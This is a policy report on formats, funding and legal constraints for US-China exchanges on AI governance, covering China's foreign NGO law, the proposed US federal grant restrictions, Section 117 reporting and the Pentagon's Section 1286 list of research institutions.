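A workshop is cheapest when the visitors are already in the country. In the same month Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar with Yao and others, so one trip covered two cities. Organisers can also hold a workshop alongside a large conference. During the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI and five partners, including Carnegie, CISS and I-AIIG, held one on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The workshop let people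 from both countries think about the problem more than a year before the two governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents.

Once a workshop is over, there is nothing left to cancel, so politics can do it little harm. The usual problem is that nobody is responsible for following up.

### The young scholars' programme

The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York non-profit separate from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, runs a working group of American and Chinese scholars with CISS. In May 2026, just before President Trump's visit to Beijing, it published paired essays by both sides. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, called for a "Framework for AI Safety" that would go beyond earlier understandings, and accepted that competition would continue within limits. Xiao Qian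 of CISS warned that treating AI mainly as a race would deepen mistrust. Both are experienced, so "Next Generation" describes the group's purpose rather than all of its authors.

Paired essays avoid the hardest part of a joint statement, which is negotiating a common text. Each author answers only for their own essay, and the reader can see where the two sides differ. A consensus document tends to hide those differences. However, a government can ignore paired essays more easily than a text that both sides have signed.

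Most programmes for young scholars treat AI as one subject among several. CISS and the University of Pennsylvania hosted more than 40 Chinese and American scholars in Beijing on 26 and 27 June 2025, and Tsinghua CISS's *The “2025 Next Generation Dialogue on China-U.S. Relations” Successfully Held* (2025) lists topics from national security to trade, without a separate heading for AI. The two institutions ran a longer programme in 2026. Participants met online from February to May in four working groups, one of which combined technology with climate, and then met in person (Tsinghua CISS's *Across Mountains and Oceans*, 2026). A few months of online work gives participants something to discuss in person, and those who cannot travel still get part of the benefit.

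Small delegations can meet many people in a short time. In the last week of June 2025, Sun Chenghao took two younger CISS members to New York and Washington, where they had 20 meetings in five days with nearly 60 people, some of them from government agencies and congressional offices (Tsinghua CISS's *Sun Chenghao Leads CISS Youth Delegation to the United States*, 2025). Because only three people had to travel, this was probably the best value of any exchange in this section.

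The main benefit of exchanges for young scholars comes years later, if the participants stay in the field and keep in touch, and many will not. These scholars may also risk more than established ones, because a record of foreign contacts can complicate an application for a government job in either country.

### Track 1.5 talks

The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue with Chinese partners began in 2023 and held its third round in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarises a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, the Chinese participants came from government agencies, local authorities and think tanks. The agenda included AI, political trust and trade.

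That account mentions officials only on the Chinese side, and the one American participant it names is the Asia Society. If no serving American official was there, the meeting was Track 1.5 for the Chinese and closer to Track 2 for the Americans. The Americans can still learn what Chinese agencies think from such a meeting, but their own points may not reach Washington unless they pass them on themselves.

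The timing was good, because the presidents had agreed three months earlier to hold AI talks and the New York trade talks were less than four weeks away. A Track 1.5 meeting at such a moment lets officials hear a proposal and ask awkward questions about it before they have to take a position. Closeness to government also makes the format fragile. Either government can tell its people not to attend, and it is most likely to do so in the weeks after a new sanction or a military incident, when a conversation would be most useful. Publicity also tends to follow official habits. CCTV reported that earlier rounds had proposed ways to strengthen cooperation, in terms too general to tell whether anyone acted on the proposals.

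### Teaching and visiting programmes

The "Shanghai-Nanjing Plus" programme, which the Johns Hopkins–Nanjing centre sponsors with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, began in 2023. In 2024 it took American professors, postgraduates, think-tank researchers and journalists to Shanghai, Nanjing and Wuhan for a week of visits to universities, museums and research institutes. Sixth Tone's *Experts Push for Joint US-China Action on Climate and AI* describes the closing round table, where local scholars and the visitors discussed climate and AI. Wang Tianchan, one of the Chinese speakers, proposed that the two countries share information on AI safety across governments, research institutes and operators.

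The programme can introduce people, but a round table at the end of a week's tour will not produce a treaty clause, and AI governance was only half of the subject. Wang was also at the Fudan workshop in March 2026, where she could meet foreign specialists in AI governance. Longer visits do more to connect people. Three of the speakers at Fudan, Cansfield, Norman and Sabrina Shih, were visiting researchers at the Safe AI Forum, and the IDAIS signatories in Beijing had called for more visiting programmes of this kind.

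Student dialogues such as Georgetown's with Tsinghua cost less than a permanent joint centre and are easier to restart after a bad year. A joint centre provides classrooms, staff and a legal presence in China, but it also gives critics in Washington a permanent institution to attack. American universities have closed joint campuses in China under political pressure, whereas short programmes usually end because applicants or sponsors lose interest.

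### The co-authored paper

American and Chinese researchers collaborated on more AI publications between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023. The annual number grew about fourfold over that period, but by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. These figures are several years old and cover all AI research, most of which is technical.

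Nobody seems to keep a comparable count for governance research, so the evidence consists of individual papers. Concordia AI and Carnegie published one in August 2024 on how international scientists should assess the risks of AI. In March 2025 they wrote another with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on AI safety as a global public good, a phrase the IDAIS scientists had used in Venice six months earlier. China Focus cites both papers in arguing that joint research on AI governance has intensified. Two papers are thin support for a trend, and these came from a think tank, a go-between and a British university, not from a pair of American and Chinese university centres.

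A paper about both countries does not need authors from both. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading figures in each country, and Durgin translated some of the Chinese ones. They found that experts in both worried about systems escaping human control. They had looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so some of that agreement comes from the method, as they more or less admit. A Chinese co-author could have said how typical the quoted scientists' views were. But Wasil and Durgin also quoted Chinese standards on content that threatens state power and wrote about the Communist Party's restrictions on speech, which a co-author in Beijing might well have asked them to leave out.

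Researchers can also put their names to a large international document. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in AI safety, had 88 signatories from 11 countries in 2025. The second edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), had contributors from Fudan, CAICT, the Safe AI Forum and American laboratories, among others. With so many names, a Chinese and an American one on the same page attract little notice, but each contributor has less say over the text.

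For two authors who already know each other, a paper takes mainly time. It can go wrong if an employer refuses to clear it, or if the authors discover halfway through that they disagree about the conclusion. Writing an outline first can reveal that disagreement before they draft the whole paper.

### Comparing the formats

The cost ratings below are relative estimates, based on the length of the exchange, the number of people who travel and the staff time needed. Deniability is how easily a participant or a government can disown what someone said. Two centres that have never worked together would do best to start with a workshop, then add a dialogue or a paper once they know who attends and who replies to emails.

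| Format | Cost | Deniability | Published output | Exposure to politics | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed recurring dialogue | High, with regular travel and permanent staff | High for remarks, lower for attendance | Sometimes agreed recommendations | Moderate; rounds can slip | The subject needs years of trust and both sides can pay for staff |
| Scientists' meeting | High per meeting | None for those who sign | Signed statement in English and Chinese | Moderate; organisers can change the venue | Scientists largely agree on a danger and want governments to hear it |
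| Single workshop | Low if visitors are already nearby | High, especially under the Chatham House rule | Short summary or nothing | Low | The partners are new to each other or want to test one idea |
| Young scholars' programme | Low to moderate | Low for essays, higher for discussions | Paired essays, sometimes none | Moderate, through visas and careers | The partners can wait years for a return |
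| Track 1.5 talks | Moderate to high | Moderate; officials speak privately but their presence may be public | Brief, general readout | High | There is a worked-out proposal and officials are willing to listen |
| Teaching and visiting programmes | Moderate for a tour, very high for a joint centre | Seldom matters | Little on policy | Low for short visits, high for joint campuses | The field needs more people who know the other country |
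| Co-authored paper | Low | None for the authors | The paper | Low to moderate, depending on employers | The question is narrow and needs evidence from both countries |

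## Paying for the exchange

Private foundations pay for most of the American side of these exchanges. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the two funders of the Brookings dialogue with CISS. Berggruen was also IDAIS's partner in Venice, and Minderoo is an Australian philanthropy that Andrew and Nicola Forrest set up with a fortune from iron ore. Their money let the two delegations meet regularly in neutral countries for five years, under two American administrations and through a pandemic.

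Federal grants would have been a poor substitute, because a new administration can cancel what the last one approved. The second Trump administration has terminated billions of dollars' worth of grants, often saying that they did not fit its policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

The size and length of the foundation grants are hard to find, so a centre drawing up its first budget would learn more from talking to an experienced organiser than from published sources.

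Another group of funders came to the subject through AI safety. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. These funders care most about catastrophic risks, so it is easier to raise American money for a meeting on loss of control or engineered pathogens than for one on AI and jobs, even if the Chinese side would rather discuss jobs.

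Foundations also withdraw from fields they have funded. The MacArthur Foundation was among the largest private funders of work on nuclear policy until it ended that programme in the early 2020s, and groups that had relied on it had to look for other funders. An exchange funded by one-year grants from a single foundation cannot honestly promise its partner another round. Having two funders is safer, especially if their grants end in different years.

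### The Chinese side

Outsiders know less about how the Chinese centres are funded. Tsinghua and Fudan are public universities, and Fudan's centre opened with support from the Shanghai city government, so the state presumably provides much of their money. The National Committee's partner in its digital economy dialogue, the China-U.S. Green Fund, is an investment fund and may well have its own money to spend.

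In many unofficial dialogues, the host pays for rooms, meals and local transport, and the visitors pay for their flights. This has a legal advantage because hardly any money crosses the border, so less of the spending is subject to the rules described below. The arrangement works less well in a third country, where neither side is at home and someone has to cover all the costs.

### China's law on foreign non-profits

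An American foundation or think tank that funds activities in mainland China is subject to the Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organizations, in force since 1 January 2017. The law applies to foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong. The police administer it, under the Ministry of Public Security.

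A foreign non-profit can operate lawfully in China in two ways. It can register a representative office, but it then needs a Chinese government body willing to supervise it, and few organisers of an occasional dialogue would go to that trouble. Or it can carry out a "temporary activity" with a Chinese partner, which would be the usual route for a workshop or short programme.

The Chinese partner does most of the paperwork for a temporary activity. It obtains any approvals its superiors require and files the plan with the police at least 15 days before the activity starts, along with the written agreement between the two sides and evidence of where the money comes from. The foreign money must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate accounts for it. The activity may last up to a year. Within 30 days of its end, the partner reports to the police on what happened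 and how it spent the money.

The law allows only state bodies, official mass organisations, public institutions and registered social organisations to be the Chinese partner. A public university such as Tsinghua qualifies, but a company does not. A go-between such as Concordia AI, which is a social enterprise, might therefore need a university to make the filing.

Wiring a grant directly to a Beijing centre is risky. A foreign non-profit that has neither registered nor filed may not fund anyone to carry out activities on the mainland, and Chinese organisations may not accept such money. The police can confiscate the funds and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. The law also forbids foreign non-profits to engage in or fund political activities, but does not define them. A seminar on how to test AI models is unlikely to break this rule, but one on how the censors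 treat AI companies might. The Chinese host will usually raise the problem first, since its name is on the filing.

Article 53 of China's law on foreign NGOs leaves cooperation between foreign and Chinese schools to the ordinary rules on educational exchange, so Stanford and Tsinghua could hold a joint workshop in Beijing without a police filing. The exemption does not cover Brookings or the Safe AI Forum, which are not schools. Meetings outside the mainland, such as those in Dubai and London, need no filing, although a grant for the Chinese centre's preparatory work on the mainland could still require one.

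Chinese law is therefore easiest on American universities and hardest on American non-profits, while American rules on money are hardest on the universities and easiest on the non-profits.

### The Wolf Amendment

American public money pays for little of this exchange directly, but it supports the universities where many of the participants work. A professor of computer science who flies to Shanghai for a workshop on AI governance may well hold a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. Federal restrictions on what grant-holders may do with Chinese partners can therefore affect the exchange.

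The oldest ban of this kind is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in the budget for fiscal year 2011 and has renewed in later spending laws. It stops NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their budgets to plan or carry out any bilateral programme or contract with China or a Chinese-owned company, unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Later versions also let the agencies proceed if they first certify to Congress that a project meets certain security conditions.

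The ban has little direct effect on AI governance. NASA has little to do with the subject, and the science office makes few grants, though the ban makes it harder for that office to sponsor a bilateral meeting of experts. The ban does not cover foundation money or multilateral work, so an American scientist on a NASA grant can belong to the same large consortium as Chinese colleagues. It matters here mainly as a model for a much broader ban.

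### The 2026 proposal to extend the ban

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget and 41 other departments and agencies proposed to rewrite the Uniform Guidance, the common rulebook for federal grants. A new section, 200.220, would bar recipients from spending federal grant money on a "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. The ban would cover travel and overheads as well as research. An agency head could allow an exception after finding that the activity posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest.

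A covered country is one that US law designates as a foreign adversary, a "country of particular concern", or subject to sanctions or restrictions on national security grounds. China meets the first two criteria. A covered entity is, among other things, any body that such a country owns or controls. This seems to include Chinese public universities, though the wording leaves room for doubt. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist with two federal grants, told China Daily (*Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling*, 2026) that the proposal would not rule out his Chinese partners. He may be wrong if those partners are public universities.

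Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, concludes that the proposal has little in common with the Wolf Amendment beyond restricting foreign collaboration. It would apply to grants from every agency, to multilateral work, and to countries other than China. It is narrower in one respect, because the Wolf Amendment also applies to an agency's own spending.

The ban would apply to work paid for with federal funds. OMB (2026) states that the clause would not stop grant-holders from collaborating with foreign partners using non-federal funds. The table applies the proposed wording to some typical cases, assuming no exception has been granted.

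| Case | Would section 200.220 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A think tank uses a foundation grant for a dialogue with CISS | No |
| A professor charges a flight to a Fudan workshop to an NSF grant | Yes |
| The same professor goes on foundation money | No |
| A university hosts Tsinghua scholars with private money but covers part of the staff costs from federal overheads | Yes, for the overheads |
| A professor spends grant-funded time on a multinational paper with Chinese public universities | Probably |
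| A federally funded scholar writes a paper with a private Chinese company | Unclear; it depends on who controls the company |

A university is most likely to overlook the fourth case. Federal grants help pay for its buildings, accountants and administrators, so if a foundation funds the exchange but refuses to pay overheads, the university could end up using federal money to support it. The simplest answer is to ask the foundation to cover overheads in full.

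Another clause would let grant-holders charge the cost of attending a conference only if the agency had expressly approved it in the terms of the grant. Scholars often hear of a useful meeting long after their grant has started, so this would hurt exchange with every country.

### The arguments over the proposal

OMB argues that Congress has already found collaboration with foreign adversaries risky for some agencies, and that a uniform rule would reduce the risk for all of them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, supports the ban and wants it to go further, by withdrawing money from projects that agencies have already approved. In its letter to OMB, the Foundation also argues that abrupt cuts to scientific grants cause waste and that researchers need certainty, but it does not explain how to end approved projects without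 that waste.

Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill in May that would bar federal research money for work with people or organisations on US government blacklists. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), the bill's definition of collaboration includes co-authorship and exchanges of personnel. Zhang describes the bill as stricter, saying it would stop researchers from working with listed entities at all while they hold a federal grant. If that is right, they could not use foundation money for such work either.

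The agencies have acted without waiting for the bill. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that the NSF, following a similar step by the Pentagon, announced in July that it would no longer let its grants pay for research with listed entities. Senior NSF grant-holders will also be barred from holding posts at those entities or accepting research support from them.

The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents 69 leading research universities, objects first to the wording. Smith, Hudson and Asbury (2026), writing for the AAU, point out that several departments designate countries under different laws and change their lists at different times, so a university could not be sure who was covered on a given day. The proposal also sets no criteria or timetable for exceptions and offers no appeal. For these reasons, they expect universities to turn down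 harmless projects to be safe. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department science official, told Zhang much the same, and added that the definition might even include allies, because the United States had put semiconductor export restrictions on 17 EU countries.

They argue that OMB lacks the legal power to do this. Congress limited the Wolf Amendment to two bodies and to bilateral work with China, and could have passed a government-wide ban if it had wanted one. This argument seems strong, because OMB concedes that the amendment applies directly only to specific agencies. OMB justifies going further on grounds of consistency, which is more a reason for Congress to act than a source of authority for OMB.

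The other objections are about consequences. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, Wagner and Simon (2026) argue that condemning all collaboration with China, without saying what is dangerous, frightens researchers off and damages American science without a matching gain in security. The Quincy Institute (2026) also objected that the rules would cut off support even in fields with little or no bearing on security. China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in publicising such warnings, adds the institute's point that Americans would know less about Chinese science. This point has some force for AI governance, where much of the value of a meeting lies in learning how the other side's rules work in practice.

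The Federation of American Scientists (2026), the AAU and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies each pointed OMB to the definitions in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law with its own list of countries and entities of concern. They disagree about what should happen when a partner is on the list. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies would end the funding. The Federation of American Scientists would rather have researchers disclose the relationship, and the AAU would limit any ban to specific circumstances and spare existing grants. Since China is on that list, a clearer definition would save universities some legal fees but would not by itself protect an exchange with Tsinghua.

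OMB received nearly 500,000 comments on the proposal. According to China Daily, a Washington Post analysis of 50,000 of them found that at least 88% opposed it and that most of the 6% in favour were copies of one form letter. The comments were about the whole proposal, including giving political appointees more control over grants, so they are weak evidence of public opinion on research with China.

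### Where the proposal stands

OMB meant the new rules to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Congress blocked them in the stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Until 11 December, OMB may not finalise the proposal or anything substantially similar, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

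As of early December nothing had replaced the block. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal to scientists to write to their representatives, warns that none of the proposed bills contains the block. OMB has asked for another stopgap until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), and Congress would have to decide whether to keep the block in it.

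Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House committee that writes the spending bills, insists that any final deal must block the rule (Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026)). The risk to universities is therefore greatest in the next few months. If Congress passes a stopgap without the block, OMB could finalise the rule before the new majority has written a spending law. A university planning an exchange for 2027 would be wise to keep federal money out of the budget now, because the restrictions on listed entities apply even if Congress blocks this rule.

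### Section 117 step by step

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires US colleges and universities that receive federal funding to report gifts from and contracts with any one foreign source worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year. The source can be a government, a company, a foundation or a person who is not a US citizen or national. The law does not forbid any of this funding, and it applies to money from any country, not only China. Think tanks do not have to report under it.

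The threshold applies to the total a university receives from one source in a calendar year. Suppose a Chinese foundation gives an American university $150,000 in March for a series of workshops and another $150,000 in September for visiting fellows. Neither payment alone would have to be reported, but the university must report both because they total $300,000. Reports are due on 31 January or 31 July, whichever comes first after the total passes the threshold, so this one would be due on 31 January.

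If the second payment had arrived the following January, each year's total would have been $150,000 and the university would have had nothing to report. It would also have had nothing to report if two unrelated donors had given $150,000 each. A university that delayed a payment until January to avoid reporting it would have to explain the delay in an investigation.

A university's fundraising office may receive one payment and its research office another, which makes the payments hard to track together. The National Law Review advises universities to keep one central record of foreign gifts and contracts throughout the year, and to write down why they classed each source as governmental or not. That classification needs particular care in an exchange with a Chinese public university.

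The government can sue a university that fails to report to make it comply, and the university may have to repay the cost of the investigation. The Education Department also treats compliance as a condition of taking part in federal student aid, and losing that aid is a far greater threat to most universities than any fine. The OMB proposal would also let agencies consider a university's Section 117 record when they assess the risk of giving it a grant. Smith and colleagues support the reporting duty but object that the proposal does not say how serious a lapse must be to count and does not give the university a chance to respond first.

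Most AI governance exchanges are too small to reach the threshold. A two-day workshop paid for by a Chinese host would fall far below it, but a funded chair, a joint laboratory or several years of fellowships could reach it. Congress may also lower the threshold. The version of the DETERRENT Act that the House passed in March 2025 would cut it to $50,000 and remove it for countries of concern such as China, so even a small contribution from a Chinese partner would have to be reported. In November 2026 the Education and State departments again urged Congress to pass the act, in a letter to university presidents and governing boards.

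The letter came with new totals for foreign gifts and contracts. American universities accepted about $9 billion between 1 August 2025 and 31 July 2026, of which about $900 million came from countries including China, Russia and North Korea, according to a wire report on EdexLive. The figures cover all subjects and don't break down the $900 million by country, so they don't show how much Chinese money goes into work on AI.

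### The Duke inquiry and the donors' names

The government has become much more interested in checking universities' reports. The Education Department had already opened investigations into Berkeley, Harvard, Pennsylvania and Michigan for incomplete or inaccurate reporting. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI helped to hold the first IDAIS meeting and Pennsylvania runs its young scholars' programme with CISS, but the investigations were not about those exchanges.

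In September 2026 the Education and State departments opened investigations into Duke University and the University of North Dakota. The first arose from Duke's partnership with Wuhan University, with which it runs a joint campus, Duke Kunshan University. The departments say that a Chinese defence-industry agency manages Wuhan University and that Chinese officials are prominent in the joint campus's leadership (JNS's *Trump admin probing Duke, University of North Dakota over funding disclosures*). Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, accused the two universities of filing late and incomplete funding disclosures and of describing at least one foreign government partner as non-governmental. Duke said it was reviewing the government's letter and was committed to complying with the law.

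The allegations are unproven, and they concern Duke's reporting, not whether it may have a campus in China. But the inquiry is broad. According to the National Law Review, the departments asked for tax records on international relationships, agreements about students and staff, and records of research collaboration. Such a request to another university could cover a small AI exchange's correspondence, even if the exchange had never received money from China.

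The other worry is that foreign donors will be named publicly. On 1 October 2026 the Association of American Universities (AAU) sued the government for deciding to publish the names of foreign donors after assuring universities that it would keep them private. A federal court in Washington temporarily barred publication the same day. The order protected only names that AAU members had reported and the government had not yet released, so it did not cover 92 entities that the Education Department had named in July. It was due to expire on 29 October unless the court extended it, and universities still had to file their reports.

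An American university may overlook why a Chinese company would care about being named on a US government list of foreign funders. The listing could attract attention from politicians in Washington, and perhaps questions in China about why the company was giving money to Americans. Before accepting such a gift, a university should tell the donor that its name may become public, and should not promise confidentiality that only a court order might protect.

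## Checking the partner against security rules

An American university usually checks a Chinese partner against the US government's lists of foreign bodies of concern before it approves joint work. Several departments keep such lists, and the Pentagon alone checks grant applicants against 13 of them. The most important one for exchange on AI governance is the Section 1286 list of foreign institutions that the Pentagon (renamed the Department of War in 2025) considers a risk to the research it funds. CISS has been on it since June 2025 and Fudan University since July 2026, so the list now covers two of the three main Chinese centres in this field.

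### Who is on the Section 1286 list

The name comes from a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, in which Congress told the Pentagon to work with universities on protecting research. Universities did not oppose this, and the Association of American Universities lists the section among the measures it has supported.

The Pentagon can list an institution for "problematic activity", which HSToday, reporting on the first list, explained as conduct that makes the misuse of Pentagon-funded research more likely. An institution can qualify if it has a history of espionage or improper technology transfer, takes direction from its country's military or intelligence services, recruits people abroad for knowledge of military value, hides such connections, or poses a serious risk of passing on unpublished research.

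The US Department of War updates the list at least once a year. It published the current version, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, on 23 July 2026. The list gives each institution's name, aliases and country but not the reason it was listed, so a listed university cannot tell what it would have to change to be removed. Of the 130 institutions, 88 are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026), and the rest are in Russia and Iran.

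The early lists consisted mostly of universities close to China's defence industry and a few military academies. The Pentagon began adding civilian universities in 2025, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks. The table shows how the July 2026 list treats the likely partners for an exchange on AI governance.

| Institution | On the list? | What an American centre should know |
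|---|---|---|
| CISS, Tsinghua University | Yes, by name | Partner of Brookings and the University of Pennsylvania |
| Tsinghua University as a whole, including I-AIIG | No | One of I-AIIG's vice deans is also deputy director of CISS |
| Fudan University | Yes, since July 2026 | The entry covers the whole university, so it includes CGAIG |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Yes, since July 2026 | Michigan had already ended its joint institute there |
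| Peking University | No | Some American universities treat it as high risk anyway |
| Tongji University | No | Helped to organise the March 2026 workshop at Fudan |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes, with ten named affiliates | Its Institute of Automation, a member of CnAISDA, is not one of the ten |
| National Defense University | Yes | Its scholars attend CISS forums |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | No | It is on the Commerce Department's Entity List |

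The Pentagon's Tsinghua entry is odd because it lists a policy centre without laboratories and omits the university's engineering departments, which do research that a foreign army might want. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) dates the addition to 24 June 2025. The centre's links with the foreign policy establishment and with military scholars may explain the choice, but that is a guess.

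### What a listing forbids

Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding universities to do fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution or its employees. Fundamental research means basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published. The ban first appeared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 (AAU, *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions*, 2024), and Congress extended it for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon treats the ban as taking effect in fiscal year 2026.

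Congress has to renew the law each year. This year's Senate defence bill would extend it again, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. A lapse would change little in practice, because the Pentagon made the same ban its own policy in January 2026 and applied it to all 13 lists.

The Department of War (2026) has published a matrix for its grant reviewers that sets out what the ban covers. The ban applies to research that a funding proposal says the applicants will carry out with a listed institution. Other ties do not disqualify an applicant, but some require "mitigation", meaning steps that the department and the university agree on to reduce the risk. Mitigation is required if, in the past five years, a key researcher on the project has held a post at a listed institution, even an honorary or visiting one, or has co-written a science or engineering journal article with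 someone who works there. Reviewers may not reject a proposal because of co-authorship alone, and a senior official can waive the ban for a particular grant.

Little of this affects a dialogue on AI governance. A comparative law paper in a policy journal would probably not count as co-authorship under the matrix, because only papers in science and engineering journals do. But a computer scientist who joins the exchange and then writes a technical paper with a Fudan colleague on testing AI models would have to explain it in Pentagon applications for the next five years. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* that such ties are hard for universities to track because scientific papers often have many international authors, some of whom contributed very little.

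The Pentagon warns researchers at the front of the list that working with any individual from a listed institution is a "compliance risk" that may affect their eligibility for federal money. This warning is much broader than the matrix, and most researchers will read it without ever seeing the matrix.

Congress has so far declined to turn the warning into law. A Senate clause would have barred any university with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with a "foreign entity of concern" starting in 2027, which could have ruled out even an unfunded agreement between two centres. A House clause would have barred lead researchers on defence projects from working with such entities for three years. The American Institute of Physics reported that negotiators cut both clauses from the 2026 act.

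Exchanges with CISS have continued since the listing. The University of Pennsylvania held its Beijing meeting of young scholars with the centre two days after the Pentagon listed it, and the two ran a longer programme together in 2026. Brookings has held at least two more rounds of its dialogue with CISS. The funding ban applies to universities, so it poses little risk to a think tank funded by foundations.

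### The audits of August 2026

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions and report by 31 August. The order from the Department of War (2026) told them to assess whether sensitive research was exposed and to end "problematic partnerships", and made their eligibility for future federal research money depend on it.

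The Pentagon did not publish the names, but a US official gave them to MeriTalk, a trade news site, which printed them in *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*. They include MIT, Harvard, Berkeley, Georgetown and Johns Hopkins, where several of the American participants in these exchanges work. Stanford, Yale and Pennsylvania are not listed, although Pennsylvania works with a listed centre. The Pentagon may have chosen institutions more for past trouble than for present ties. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that many of the 30 had appeared in the committee's investigations, and that some had tried to obscure their relationships or had misled investigators (House Select Committee on China's *Pentagon Right to Order National Security Audits of Federally-Funded Research at Universities* (2026)).

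On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties it had identified, and counted more than 80 "termination-related actions". That could mean ending a degree programme or one professor's unpaid title, and an average of about three per university suggests that many were small. Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) noted that universities had also ended relationships with bodies that were not on the list, as a precaution. The Pentagon's official release, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026), praises seven universities for not "settling for minimum compliance". This gives universities that want similar praise a reason to cut more ties than they have to.

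Virginia Tech, one of the seven, ran a joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University, which is on the list along with two of its defence laboratories. In 2025 Virginia Tech decided to close the programme gradually, admitting no new students but letting enrolled students continue until 2029. In October 2026, after the audit, a university spokesperson said the programme would instead end with that academic year. The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026) reported that it was unclear what would happen to the enrolled students. The university also had to explain recent papers written with Shandong University, which was added to the list in July, and said they came from a collaboration that had ended in 2019.

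### Earlier closures

American universities were closing joint institutes in China before the audits. Georgia Tech announced in September 2024 that it would leave the institute it ran in Shenzhen with Tianjin University, which had been on the Entity List since 2020. A House committee report from that period, available on GovInfo, has chapters on this institute and on the University of Pittsburgh's with Sichuan University. One of the committee's charges is that Georgia Tech's institute hosted conferences that advanced China's defence objectives, so the criticism extended beyond laboratory work.

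Berkeley said the same month that it was giving up its share in an institute it had built with Tsinghua, also in Shenzhen. It could not see research there that only the other partners conducted. In January 2025 Michigan ended its nearly twenty-year partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after a letter from Moolenaar. Prosecutors had charged five Chinese students from the joint programme with misleading investigators about a night-time visit to a military training site in Michigan.

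Michigan acted 18 months before the Pentagon listed its partner, and Tsinghua as a whole is still not on the list. In both cases, pressure from Congress was enough without a listing. Outside the US, Australia has ended a joint science college between the Australian National University and Shandong University, and in September 2026 Britain told its universities to stop working with a Chinese institute that its security services consider a front for espionage.

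The institutes that closed taught engineering and science to large numbers of students. There is no sign that any of these universities also closed a dialogue on AI governance then, but a professor who proposes one now has to ask a research office that has just dealt with the closure of an institute.

### Are the reasons good ones?

The government's argument is strongest for engineering. Under its military-civil fusion policy, China encourages civilian research to serve its armed forces. Kharon reports that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong worked on parts for hypersonic anti-ship missiles while keeping ties with American universities and companies. Fudan's school of microelectronics lists military-civil fusion among its goals, and a chip company linked to the university is on the Entity List for supplying China's military. Kharon earns money from such findings, but they are specific, and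 Fudan's own stated goals support them.

None of this concerns Fudan's AI governance centre, whose research includes the rules in 40 economies. By listing the whole university, the Pentagon has treated a seminar on regulation the same way as a chip laboratory. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the lists are a "name and shame" device with narrower legal requirements than the Entity List. Such a device works by making people nervous, and seminar organisers are easily worried.

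The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and politicising normal exchange. Philip Altbach, a scholar of higher education at Boston College, told Times Higher Education that the best policy was to keep research ties with China and verify them, since Chinese research is improving. His argument fits AI governance well, because a workshop's published agenda and speaker list usually show what it is about. The universities have mostly complied and said little in public.

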